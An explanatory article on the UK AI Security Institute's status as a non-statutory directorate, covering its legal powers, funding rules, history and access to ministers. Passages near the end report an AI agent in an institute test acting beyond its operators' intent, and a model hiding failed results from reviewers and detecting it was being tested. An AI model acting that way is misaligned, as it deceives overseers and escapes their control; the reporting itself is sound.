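# The UK AI Security Institute's status as a non-statutory directorate of a government department

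## The institute and the kinds of public body it could have been

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test advanced AI systems, study the risks those systems pose and report their findings to policymakers in Britain and allied countries. It is part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. From November 2023 until July 2026 it was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a unit of civil servants who answered to the department's ministers. No Act of Parliament creates the institute or defines its job. British public bodies come in several forms, which are hard for an outsider to tell apart by name.

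### What the institute does

AISI's central job is testing AI models before their release. Developers give its researchers early access to a model, and the researchers measure how far it can help with a cyberattack, whether its safeguards stop misuse, and whether it could copy itself or evade attempts to control it. They continue testing models after release. Other teams look for ways to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, or study how such systems might influence people's views. AISI says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in funding a year and over £15 million for grants to outside researchers.

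In one recent study, the AI Security Institute compared the cyber abilities of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with those of closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A minister can use such a figure to judge how long the country has after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model before it becomes freely available.

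The institute's main audience is governments, but companies receive test results on their own models, and other researchers can use its software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them in the United States, already use Inspect, the institute's free tool for running evaluations. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are also working out how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision.

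The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology launched the institute with a policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which gave it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information voluntarily between companies, governments and the public. The institute is not a regulator, so a developer may release a model even after the institute finds a worrying result. It also does not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

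### From taskforce to institute

The organisation has had four names and two parent departments in a little over three years.

- 24 April 2023, Foundation Model Taskforce. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for a team that would report directly to the two of them, as the press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* records. Foundation models are large AI systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that can do many different tasks.
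- 7 September 2023, Frontier AI Taskforce. The new name marked a turn towards the risks of the most advanced models. In its first progress report the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself "a start-up inside government".
- November 2023, AI Safety Institute. DSIT turned the taskforce into a permanent institution.
- 14 February 2025, AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament ten days later, explained that the new name better fitted the institute's focus on risks with security implications.
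- 22 July 2026, transfer to the Cabinet Office. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, and the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* listed the institute among the things that would move.

The work changed most in November 2023, when the institute began. Ministers had wanted the original taskforce both to make AI safe and to spread its use through the economy and public services. The institute took the research team and the safety evaluations, while DSIT kept the search for public-sector uses and the effort to build up Britain's own AI capabilities as ordinary policy work. The change of 2025 was, on paper, only a change of name. The government's online register lists the *AI Safety Institute* as a "sub organisation" of DSIT that closed on 14 February 2025 because it had a new name, with the AI Security Institute as its successor.

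The taskforce remained part of the department even though it had direct access to the prime minister. The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement from that September, describes a research team working beside civil servants under a senior DSIT official. That official reported to the department's permanent secretary, who, as accounting officer, had to answer to Parliament for how the department spent its money.

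The move to the Cabinet Office seems to have taken effect quickly. On 23 September, the Cabinet Office published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and GOV.UK, the government's central website, now lists the institute under the Cabinet Office. But in late November 2026, four months after the move was announced, the "About" page on the institute's own website still placed it within DSIT. So did the footer beneath de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the institute's directors posted on 30 November. The mismatch has no legal effect, but anyone who relies on the institute's website will get the wrong department.

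### Four British forms

A minister can keep a new public task inside the department or give it to an arm's-length body, an organisation that ministers fund and oversee but do not run from day to day. The Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies Handbook*, 2016 guidance that the government still refers officials to, bases the choice on how much freedom from ministerial control the task needs. Executive agencies, non-departmental public bodies and non-ministerial departments are the three kinds of arm's-length body, so a directorate does not count as one.

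AISI is a directorate, a form the handbook does not list because it mainly covers bodies that stand somewhat apart from departments. The closest match is what the Cabinet Office calls an office or taskforce, a distinct team within a department that a minister can set up at will and that follows the department's rules. Some of these teams have a chair from outside the civil service who gives advice and direction. AISI's chair is Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. The guidance says offices and taskforces usually last less than three years, but AISI has already lasted longer, and its founders meant it to be permanent.

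An executive agency, such as the Met Office, the national weather service, is a unit of a department with its own management and targets. The government's guidance page *Public bodies* describes such agencies as administratively distinct from the department but legally part of it. Ministers keep control of policy, and the agency delivers a service. For a technical organisation like AISI, this would have been the smallest increase in independence from ministers.

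Non-departmental public bodies are separate from the department. The Environment Agency, which regulates pollution and manages flood risk in England, is one. Ministers set the broad framework and normally appoint the chair, and the organisation runs itself. Most have legal personality, meaning they can own property, sign contracts, employ people and be sued in their own name.

A non-ministerial department, such as the Food Standards Agency, is a government department without its own minister. Governments use this form when they judge direct political oversight unnecessary or inappropriate, although a minister from another department usually answers for it in Parliament.

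The practical differences lie largely in who employs the staff and how the money arrives:

| Form | Usual legal position | Staff | Money and accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate or office | Part of the department | Civil servants, with outside help if needed | Department's budget; no accounts of its own |
| Executive agency | Part of the department, under separate management | Civil servants | Department's budget; own accounts, which the department then merges into its own |
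| Non-departmental public body | Outside the department, with legal personality | Public servants, mostly not civil servants | Usually a grant from the department; own accounts |
| Non-ministerial department | A department in its own right | Civil servants | Usually its own sum voted by Parliament; own accounts |

Under the Cabinet Office's decision chart, a task moves from a department to an arm's-length body when it requires outside technical expertise and political impartiality. AISI's work clearly requires the expertise, but whether it requires the impartiality is less clear. Its founders argued for independence from companies. The Frontier AI Taskforce wanted a neutral third party to test models so that developers would not assess their own, and DSIT's founding paper similarly described evaluations free of commercial pressure. A team inside a ministry can meet that standard, since neither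 argument depends on independence from ministers.

Departments are also supposed to treat a new public body as a last resort. Under the government guidance *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's Length Bodies*, they need formal approval from Cabinet Office ministers and the Chief Secretary to the Treasury before they announce one. Governments still create such bodies when they want to. The prime minister's July 2026 reorganisation, which moved AISI without putting it at arm's length, also set up a OneGov Delivery Agency to run services such as civil service pensions, official cars and security vetting at arm's length.

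### Separateness, statutory existence and statutory powers

Arguments about AISI's status often treat three separate questions as one: whether it is independent of ministers, whether an Act creates it, and whether legislation gives it powers. An organisation can have any one of these features without the others.

How separate a public body is from government depends on who appoints its leaders, who employs its staff and who takes its daily decisions. Separateness is a matter of degree, and official labels match it only roughly. *Public bodies*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, gives the example of Defence Equipment and Support, which buys equipment for the armed forces. The organisation called itself an executive agency in its 2014/15 accounts, but the Cabinet Office did not classify it as one until 2020, and the reclassification brought no major change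 in how it worked.

An organisation can be separate from a ministerial department without an Act of Parliament. The British Council, which promotes British culture and education abroad, is a non-departmental public body that exists by royal charter, a formal grant from the Crown. Non-ministerial departments usually begin with a decision by the prime minister.

An Act can establish a public body without making it a separate legal entity. The Prison Act 1952 established the Independent Monitoring Boards, groups of unpaid volunteers who check on the welfare of prisoners. Each board is therefore a statutory body, which normally only legislation can abolish, but it has no legal personality. The Secretary of State appoints the boards' members, and their costs go through the department's accounts.

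A public body's powers are a separate matter from its legal status and its independence from ministers. The most useful comparison with AISI is the Investment Security Unit, a team of officials who screen company takeovers for threats to national security. It moved from the Cabinet Office to the business department in the same reshuffle that brought AISI into the Cabinet Office. Like AISI, it is a unit inside a ministry, and no Act creates it. But the National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers demand information about a deal and block it, and the unit's officials apply those powers on their behalf, so companies have to take its questions seriously. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, by contrast, is a statutory body of outside experts who advise ministers free of political control but cannot make anyone follow the advice. According to the Institute for Government, advisory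 bodies of this kind tend to have the most independence from ministers of any public bodies.

AISI is not a separate body. Its staff work within a department, under ministers who can reshape it as they see fit. When Kyle told Parliament in 2025 "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute", he was reporting a decision that was his to make. No statute establishes AISI either. DSIT presented its founding document to Parliament as a command paper, which sets out what the government has decided but makes no law. AISI also has no statutory powers. It cannot compel a company to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and only legislation could give it that power.

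The three are independent, so changing one would not change the others. An Act that only established the institute would not oblige any developer to hand over a model. Parliament could also give Cabinet Office ministers a power to demand models, and AISI could use it on their behalf while remaining a unit of the department, no more distant from ministers than it is now.

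## What a directorate can and cannot do in law

AISI has no separate legal personality, so its staff sign contracts and hire people on behalf of a minister. Each contract or hire is lawful only if the minister has the power to make it and Parliament has voted the money for it.

### Acting in the minister's name

Officials can use a minister's powers under a rule set out in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). In law, the official's decision is the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it. The case arose after an official signed a notice in 1942 requisitioning Carltona's food factory. The regulations gave that power to the Commissioners of Works, whose functions a minister carried out, and the company objected that the minister had never considered its case. The Court of Appeal ruled against the company. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions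 to perform each one personally, so Parliament must expect their officials to do much of the work.

Under the Carltona principle, officials can exercise a minister's powers without formal delegation, so when a team leader at AISI agrees a testing plan with a company, the responsible minister has legally agreed it. Courts make exceptions for some decisions that Parliament meant the minister to take in person. In 2020 the Supreme Court quashed the convictions of Gerry Adams, the former Sinn Féin leader, for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, because the Secretary of State had not personally considered the order that detained him. Nothing AISI does at present is close to a decision of that kind. A more practical limit is that the principle covers only a minister's own officials, so if the institute became a separate organisation outside the department, its staff would need powers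 of their own.

### What ministers may do without an Act

Many of a minister's powers do not come from statute. Under the rules attached to HM Treasury's *DAO 02/26 letter* (2026), which revised part of the government's spending rulebook, ministers may generally do "anything that legislation does not prohibit or limit". The reasoning is that the Crown is a legal person, so it can, like any other person, sign contracts, hire staff, talk to companies and publish what it finds. Lawyers usually call these common-law powers. They differ from prerogative powers, such as the power to make treaties, which only the Crown has.

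Most of AISI's daily work doesn't require an Act of Parliament. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, and a developer can show an unreleased model to any evaluator it trusts, including civil servants. Like private evaluators, civil servants need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, and they have to obey the law on computer misuse and personal data. In the institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology accordingly made information-sharing subject to existing privacy and data rules.

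Judges disagree about how far common-law powers reach. The broad view is nicknamed "the Ram doctrine", after a 1945 memorandum by Sir Granville Ram, then the government's chief legislative drafter. The Court of Appeal took a similar view in *R v Secretary of State for Health, ex parte C* (2000). The health department kept a list of people whose fitness to work with children was in doubt. No Act authorised the list, but the court held it lawful because a private person could have kept one. In 2008, in a case about reorganising local councils, Lord Justice Carnwath argued that ministers may use such powers only for the public benefit and for recognisably governmental purposes. Lord Justice Richards doubted that the law imposed that limit.

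The Supreme Court has not settled how far the Crown can act without statutory authority. In a 2013 case about immigration rules, Lord Sumption accepted that the Crown can do managerial things without statute, such as making contracts and hiring staff. He doubted that it could be compared to a private person when carrying out acts of government proper. AISI's work is probably lawful whether or not that doubt is correct. Hiring researchers and buying computing time are managerial, and testing AI systems for danger clearly serves a public purpose. Publishing a damaging result about a named company's product is the activity most open to argument, but it resembles the health department's list, which the court allowed.

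### The annual vote and the 1932 concordat

A legal power to act does not include the money to use it. Each year the government asks Parliament for departmental spending in documents called Estimates, and a Supply and Appropriation Act then authorises the sums. HM Treasury's *Main Supply Estimates 2026 to 2027* (2026) went to the Commons on 29 April. The resulting Act, UK Parliament's *Supply and Appropriation (Main Estimates) Act 2026*, is dated 15 July, a week before the prime minister broke up DSIT. Parliament votes these sums to departments, so AISI depends on a share of its parent department's money. A few kinds of spending, but not AISI's, need no annual vote because Parliament has authorised them permanently. The *Consolidated Fund Account 2025 26* gives the salaries of senior judges as an example.

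Parliament and the Treasury argued for decades over whether a continuing activity needs an Act that defines it as well as the annual vote of funds. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the government's spending rulebook, traces the dispute to the 1860s, when governments were routinely funding new activities from a reserve without seeking specific powers. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine departments' spending, objected then and again in 1885, 1908 and 1930.

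In 1932 the committee took the general view that where a department was to exercise a continuing function, especially one with costs beyond the current year, a specific statute should define its powers and duties, subject to recognised exceptions. The Treasury agreed that practice "should normally accord" with this view and promised to keep working towards it, and this exchange is the concordat. Its wording gives the government some discretion, and it is a political undertaking, so nobody can go to court simply because a department has ignored it.

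The Treasury still adjusts how the concordat applies. In Parallel Parliament's *Public Expenditure* (2025), James Murray, the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, acknowledged that it had been unclear whether setting up government-owned companies under ordinary company law was consistent with the concordat. The Treasury revised its guidance after an exchange of letters with the committee.

Under the current rules, which put the concordat into practice, a department can rely on the annual vote alone for routine running costs, such as pay, rent and cleaning, and for activities under the prerogative, such as defence. With explicit Treasury consent, it can also do so for a project that lasts no more than two years in total or costs no more than £2.75 million a year. The Treasury raised the cash limit in 2025 to reflect inflation, according to another written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Public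 Expenditure* (2025). Most other lasting activities need their own legislation before the department spends money on delivering them. According to HM Treasury, paying a new grant or setting up a new public sector organisation normally has to wait for an Act.

### Why the concordat does not force an Act for AISI

AISI does not qualify for the exception for small or short projects, because it has existed for three years and its budget is many times £2.75 million. The two-year allowance would not have covered its first two years either, because DSIT announced a permanent institute in November 2023, and HM Treasury does not let departments use the allowance as a grace period for a service they mean to continue. Pay and rent count as routine, but multi-million-pound research contracts and a grants programme are hard to describe that way.

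Section 5 of the Science and Technology Act 1965 fills the gap by letting the Secretary of State spend money that Parliament provides on "carrying on or supporting scientific research", and on spreading the results and putting them to practical use. DSIT expressly relied on section 5 for its grants under the Alignment Project, a research fund that it supported alongside other funders. The words "carrying on" are just as useful to the institute because they cover research that the government does itself, and measuring whether a model can break into a computer network is research in the ordinary sense.

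The concordat therefore does not require an Act for the institute as it now works. One could still object that the committee originally asked for a statute that defines powers and duties, while section 5 defines a power in very general terms and places no duty on anyone to test an AI system. A minister could stop all the testing without breaching it. That is a reasonable complaint about the spirit of the concordat, but plenty of other government research relies on the same section, and it would be odd to single out AISI.

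The argument for an Act would become stronger if the institute took on work other than research. Studying incidents that involve AI agents fits section 5, but a permanent emergency service that companies could call on would be much harder to fit. If that service cost a significant amount, it would probably need its own legislation.

Courts enforce the limits of spending statutes. In 1994 the High Court ruled that the foreign secretary had acted unlawfully in approving aid for the Pergau dam in Malaysia. The Act allowed spending to promote development, and the court found the project too uneconomic to qualify. A court could likewise rule an AISI grant unlawful if it had little to do with research.

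Section 5 also requires Treasury consent, which gives the Treasury more control than it has over most spending. If a department breaks an ordinary spending limit, the Treasury can sometimes approve the payment afterwards. But a payment made without consent that a statute requires is unlawful, and later approval cannot make it lawful. The Treasury can, however, approve a class of payments in advance if they meet detailed criteria.

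### Following one grant through

A university team that won an Alignment Project grant while the institute was still in DSIT would have dealt mostly with AISI. Under DSIT's standard agreement for the project, the grant manager is a research lead at the institute, and reviews take place every month. But AISI is not a party to the agreement. The other party is "the Authority", which the template never defines, though a tax clause refers to the university paying the Secretary of State. DSIT was clearer about a sister scheme, the AISI Challenge Fund, which offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project. In its notice, DSIT (2025) described the fund as "delivered by the AI Security Institute on behalf of DSIT".

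The Secretary of State can sign the university's contract because the office is a corporation sole, a legal person that stays the same when one minister replaces another. The contract therefore remains in force after a reshuffle. The template makes payment conditional on Treasury approval and cites section 5 as the authority for the grant, though it gets the Act's title slightly wrong. Section 5 also allows the minister to attach terms to the grant, including repayment, interest and a duty to supply information.

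The department's accounting officer answers for the grant and must be satisfied that it is within the law and the spending rules, meets proper standards of conduct, offers good value and can work in practice. If a minister insists on a grant that fails one of these tests, the accounting officer must ask for a written instruction before going ahead. The head of the aid ministry asked for one over the Pergau dam, three years before the court ruled.

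The grant manager and the university's representative have 15 working days to settle most kinds of dispute before it goes to more senior people. After that, the courts of England and Wales decide. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue the government, and a claim over an unpaid instalment would be brought against the department or its minister, never against AISI. The university would not have much to claim, because the agreement limits the government's liability to paying the grant when it is due, and either party can end the arrangement with 30 working days' notice. A university that misuses the money may have to repay all of it within 30 days of a demand.

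An independent auditor has to confirm each year that the university has spent the grant on the agreed work. The National Audit Office can inspect the university's use of the money for up to seven years after the agreement ends. It also audits the department's accounts for Parliament, including the institute's spending. A serious irregularity can lead to a public hearing before the Public Accounts Committee.

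AISI also contracts through its parent department, DSIT. In July 2025 Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, won a £5 million contract against 17 other bidders to help AISI test the cyber and autonomous abilities of AI models. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) names the buyer as a commercial team that DSIT shared with the energy department. Any challenge to the award would go to the High Court. A memorandum of understanding with an AI company, by contrast, is normally not legally binding, so neither side can sue if the other stops cooperating.

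AISI's move to the Cabinet Office means that agreements DSIT's ministers made for it need to be transferred before a Cabinet Office minister can enforce them. The government needed a similar transfer when it created DSIT in 2023, and the *Transfer of Functions (National Security and Investment Act 2021 etc) Order 2023* passed property, rights and liabilities to the new Secretary of State.

The power to make new grants is a further difficulty, because section 5 gives it to "the Secretary of State" and the Cabinet Office's senior minister has usually held a different title. In law, "the Secretary of State" means any of the Secretaries of State, so the power can pass between most departments without formality. When an earlier government moved science into the Cabinet Office, the *Transfer of Functions (Science) Order 1992* passed several functions under the 1965 Act to the Minister for the Civil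 Service and dealt with section 5 separately. Today's ministers could make a similar order. They might also be able to route grants through the business department, because Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, holds a joint post there and in the Cabinet Office, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*. Someone would have to arrange either solution, but neither would require a new Act of Parliament.

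### What needs an Act of Parliament

Common-law powers do not let a minister interfere with other people's rights. Like a private citizen, a minister cannot walk into a company's offices and copy its files unless the law specifically allows it. *Entick v Carrington* (1765) established this against a Secretary of State, whose messengers had broken into a writer's house and taken his papers on a ministerial warrant alone. AISI's staff therefore cannot enter a developer's premises, seize a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or order the company to hand them over.

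For a similar reason, AISI cannot make binding rules. In the *Case of Proclamations* (1610), the judges advised that the king could not create a new offence by announcing it. AISI can publish guidance on safe testing, but a company that ignores it has broken no law. The institute also cannot fine a developer or stop a release. If a minister publicly told a company to withdraw a model, the company might well comply, but the instruction would not be legally binding.

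A developer could agree by contract to provide its models before release, and the minister could enforce that contract in court. Section 5 similarly allows a grant to carry a duty to provide information. Neither method works on a company that does not agree to it, and the largest developers have little need for a government research grant.

None of these limits comes from AISI being a directorate. Under the Carltona principle, its staff could use any new power that Parliament gave their minister, as the Investment Security Unit's officials already do. Asked in July 2025 whether DSIT planned to give the institute statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark made no commitment to do so in her written answer and said that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems. Baroness Lloyd gave much the same answer that October to a question about binding regulatory functions. Both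 exchanges are headed "AI Security Institute".

Being a directorate imposes other limits, mostly on the institute's dealings with its own department. AISI cannot own its computers, and the copyright in what its civil servants write belongs to the Crown. Its director cannot take the department to court over a budget cut. Even a signed promise from ministers to leave its research alone would have no legal force, because AISI is part of the Crown and the Crown cannot make a contract with itself. If a minister told the institute not to test a particular model, its staff would have no legal right to go ahead.

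## Why it was built inside a department: speed and ministerial backing

The institute inherited its form from the AI taskforce of April 2023, which ministers said they had modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, a team of officials and outside specialists who secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. The Vaccine Taskforce sat inside the business department, and its first chair, the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, reported directly to the prime minister. The AI taskforce copied its place inside a ministry, its chair from outside the civil service and its direct access to Downing Street.

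### The reasons on record

Ministers gave speed as a reason early on. In the UK government's press release of 18 June 2023, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, they promised the team "the same agility and delegated authority" as the body it was modelled on.

Hogarth put more weight on expertise. He wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report that when he arrived that June, DSIT employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. He quoted former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's claim that nobody in government could get the technology right, and replied that this could not be true if society was to manage AI successfully. TIME's profile *Ian Hogarth*, published before that year's summit, describes his aim as building capacity inside government for safety research that only companies could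 then do.

In the institute's founding paper that November, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also argued that governments should provide publicly accountable evaluations and must understand AI better to regulate it well. It said that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge.

These are good reasons for the state to do the work itself instead of leaving it to companies or universities, but they are weaker reasons for choosing a directorate, since an executive agency or a statutory body is also part of the state. The founding paper, the press releases and Hogarth's progress reports mention no other legal form, and if ministers compared the options, they did not publish the comparison.

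Ministers knew that alternatives existed. According to the press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, Matt Clifford advised the prime minister on the taskforce's development. He was then the chair of ARIA, a research funder that Parliament had created by statute the year before. The same press release includes a warm endorsement from the chair of the Alan Turing Institute, an independent charity that was already the national institute for data science and AI. Ministers could have asked either organisation to take on the job, and their reasons for not doing so have to be inferred.

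Speed was the most likely reason for building it inside the department in April. ARIA had taken nearly two years to go from announcement to formal launch, and ministers wanted a team within months. In November, DSIT was making the organisation permanent and could have chosen a permanent form to match. But by then the organisation had a working research team that was about to start testing unreleased models, and moving those people to a new employer would have interrupted their work. That is probably why DSIT kept it inside the department, though nobody involved seems to have said so at the time.

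Later accounts give tidier reasons for building the institute inside government. On its website, the AI Security Institute now compares its design to that of a startup, and says this gives it a private company's speed as well as the state's authority. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, argued that a body representing the public should make the pivotal decisions about AI, and that governments are the only legitimate source of them. People may have had both arguments in mind in 2023. Hogarth used the startup comparison that September, but the idea that the founders set out to combine public authority with private agility reads more like a description of the result than of their original plan.

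### From announcement to first tests

The taskforce did move quickly by the standards of a new public body.

| Date | Time since announcement | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | – | Ministers announce the taskforce |
| 18 June 2023 | 8 weeks | Ministers name Hogarth as chair |
| July 2023 | About 3 months | Hogarth starts hiring researchers |
| 7 September 2023 | 19 weeks | First progress report; research director and first outside partners announced |
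| 1 November 2023 | 27 weeks | Researchers demonstrate AI risks at the Bletchley Park summit |
| 5 February 2024 | 41 weeks | The institute says pre-deployment testing has begun |
| May 2024 | 13 months | First technical results published; Inspect released |

Most of these dates come from Hogarth's own progress reports, which also served as recruitment advertisements and are cheerful in tone. He preferred to measure progress by the research team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from 3 in June to 50 in September, and Hogarth (2023) put it at 150 by the end of October. This measure can make a small team look more experienced than it is, because a single senior professor can add a decade. The total grew much more slowly after October, and the AI Safety Institute reported 168 years in January 2024. By February it had hired 23 technical researchers. Still, in less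 than ten months, a department with one specialist had acquired a team able to test unreleased models.

Much of the taskforce's speed came from using what the government already had. From the first day it could use the budget of DSIT and the legal powers of its minister, so nobody had to set up a payroll or wait for a bill to pass. Its researchers got computing power with help from 10DS, the data science team in Downing Street. Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, became its director. By late October the taskforce had 11 partner organisations, including ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. An arm's-length body could have hired the same partners, but it would first have needed the legal and financial arrangements to do so.

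The taskforce moved quickly without being exempt from government rules, although the June press release's mention of delegated authority may have suggested otherwise. Hogarth's first report stated that the taskforce "plays by the same rules as the rest of government", including the usual Treasury controls on spending and the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. Hogarth had to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models. A year into the job, in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, he mentioned the "difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome" but did not explain what they were.

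Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind to become one of the institute's research directors and later its chief scientist, gives a more encouraging account. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave the institute, Irving (2026) said that friction with the rest of government had in many ways eased over time, and that people tended to give the institute more freedom when it used the freedom it had to produce results. This suggests that a directorate can earn freedom it doesn't get automatically, although colleagues who gave it informally could also take it back.

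Being inside a department made a fast start possible, but a comparison with the United States makes that legal form look less decisive. The American AI Safety Institute began at about the same time and also sat inside a government department, the Department of Commerce. According to TIME, it signed agreements for access to unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models only in August 2024, at least six months after its British counterpart had started testing such models. The British institute had around ten times the budget and a prime minister who had personally asked for the models.

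### Tests that draw on secret knowledge

DSIT's most specific reason for a state body was national security. Testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon requires questions that separate a workable method from one that merely sounds right. Many of the people who can write such questions work in defence laboratories and intelligence agencies. The questions may be secret because they reveal which steps are difficult, so the people who write them and mark the model's answers need security clearance, and the results have to stay on a secure system.

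Working inside government made this easier to organise. The taskforce's first advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, along with the deputy national security adviser and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. TIME reports that AI researchers and national-security officials ran the early tests in mixed teams. Before the Bletchley summit, the government published a discussion paper on AI risks that included previously classified information, which an outside research group could not have decided to release.

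Even if testers had security clearance, a company's staff might be able to see their questions when they reached a model through the company's own computers. Officials worried about this in 2023. According to TIME, they reached a compromise in which the companies would keep no logs of the institute's tests and would not require individual testers to identify themselves. This helps, but an official would probably still hesitate to send a truly secret question to a company's server.

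The security argument is strong, but other legal forms can also protect secrets. AWE, which designs and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads, is a non-departmental public body, and GCHQ has had a statutory basis since 1994. Both handle secrets at least as sensitive as anything in an AI evaluation. A separate AISI could have employed security-cleared staff and worked with the intelligence agencies, but this would have taken longer to arrange, so the security argument is partly an argument about speed.

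### The line to ministers

Political backing shows most clearly in how the institute first got access to models. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in the cabinet room. According to TIME, he surprised them by turning from the economic opportunities of AI to its risks, and got each to agree to let the taskforce test models before release. The taskforce was about a month old and did not yet have a chair. Clifford told TIME that governments had established ways of communicating with each other but not with OpenAI and Anthropic, so a request from the prime minister probably carried more weight than any letter from a new research team.

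Ministers gave Hogarth a direct reporting line and publicly backed the institute's foreign partnerships. In 2024 Michelle Donelan signed the agreement linking it to its American counterpart, and a few weeks later she and her Canadian opposite number announced a similar partnership.

The institute's connection to Downing Street has since run largely through people who have held posts in both. Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, as the Cabinet Office noted when she stepped back from the two full-time roles. Henry de Zoete, now one of the institute's directors, was Sunak's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024. According to his official biography, the UK government's *Henry De Zoete*, his work as adviser included establishing the institute. A directorate's legal form makes such overlaps easy, though it doesn't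 require them, because everyone already works for the same government.

Since the move to the Cabinet Office, Kanishka Narayan has been the minister who speaks for the institute. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said the prime minister had given him a seat at the cabinet table because the government's first responsibility was to keep the country safe. The institute therefore has a spokesman in cabinet, where ministers settle their biggest decisions, while many larger parts of government do not.

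The arrangement also obliges ministers to answer for what the institute does. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to the Commons on 7 September, Narayan (2026) cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. He then had to tell MPs that an AI agent with internet access had acted beyond what its operators intended in one of the institute's own tests. AISI had stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. If the institute were an arm's-length body, its head, rather than the minister, would normally have had to explain such a failure first.

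### The letter of 29 November 2026

The best-documented example of the institute's access to the prime minister took place over three days. On Saturday 28 November, Andy Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. A four-page letter from the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, is dated the next day. On Monday Burnham quoted its conclusion to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister several times a year. The institute published the letter that afternoon at his request, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

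The directors wrote to the prime minister about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human involvement. They said it had "come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations, and that they knew of no reliable evidence that those techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They concluded that AI could advance beyond people's ability to oversee and control it, though they described themselves as "highly uncertain".

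They supported the warning with figures from companies and from their own tests. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) lists several. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. When the institute evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85% of runs it suspected it was being tested. That suspicion matters for the institute's work because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

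Burnham announced a good deal that day. He created an AI Cabinet Committee, a group of ministers that he will chair, to deal with both the opportunities and the risks. He said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. The agreement would rest on four principles:

- Developers should keep AI under human control, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
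- Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The institute is responsible for publishing details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Burnham also offered its expertise to other countries and to AI companies. That evening Downing Street published a separate two-page letter from Burnham, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

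Some of this work was already under way, so the prime minister was not simply acting on the institute's warning. Narayan had said on 12 October that AI would be a central focus of the G20 presidency and that the institute would take a significant role in technical standards. He also promised an initial view, that same afternoon, of the areas that needed progress. The institute therefore already had the task, which gained a deadline and a summit in November. The new committee is more likely to have been a response to the letter, but Burnham had other reasons to create it. A cyberattack had knocked services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and he told MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted it.

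The letter also helped Burnham, because he wanted to make a public case for international rules and a warning from the government's own scientists strengthened it. The episode is good evidence that the directors can get a technical argument to the prime minister at very short notice. It is weaker evidence that they can change his mind, because he seems to have been moving in their direction already.

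### Whether another form would have had the same hearing

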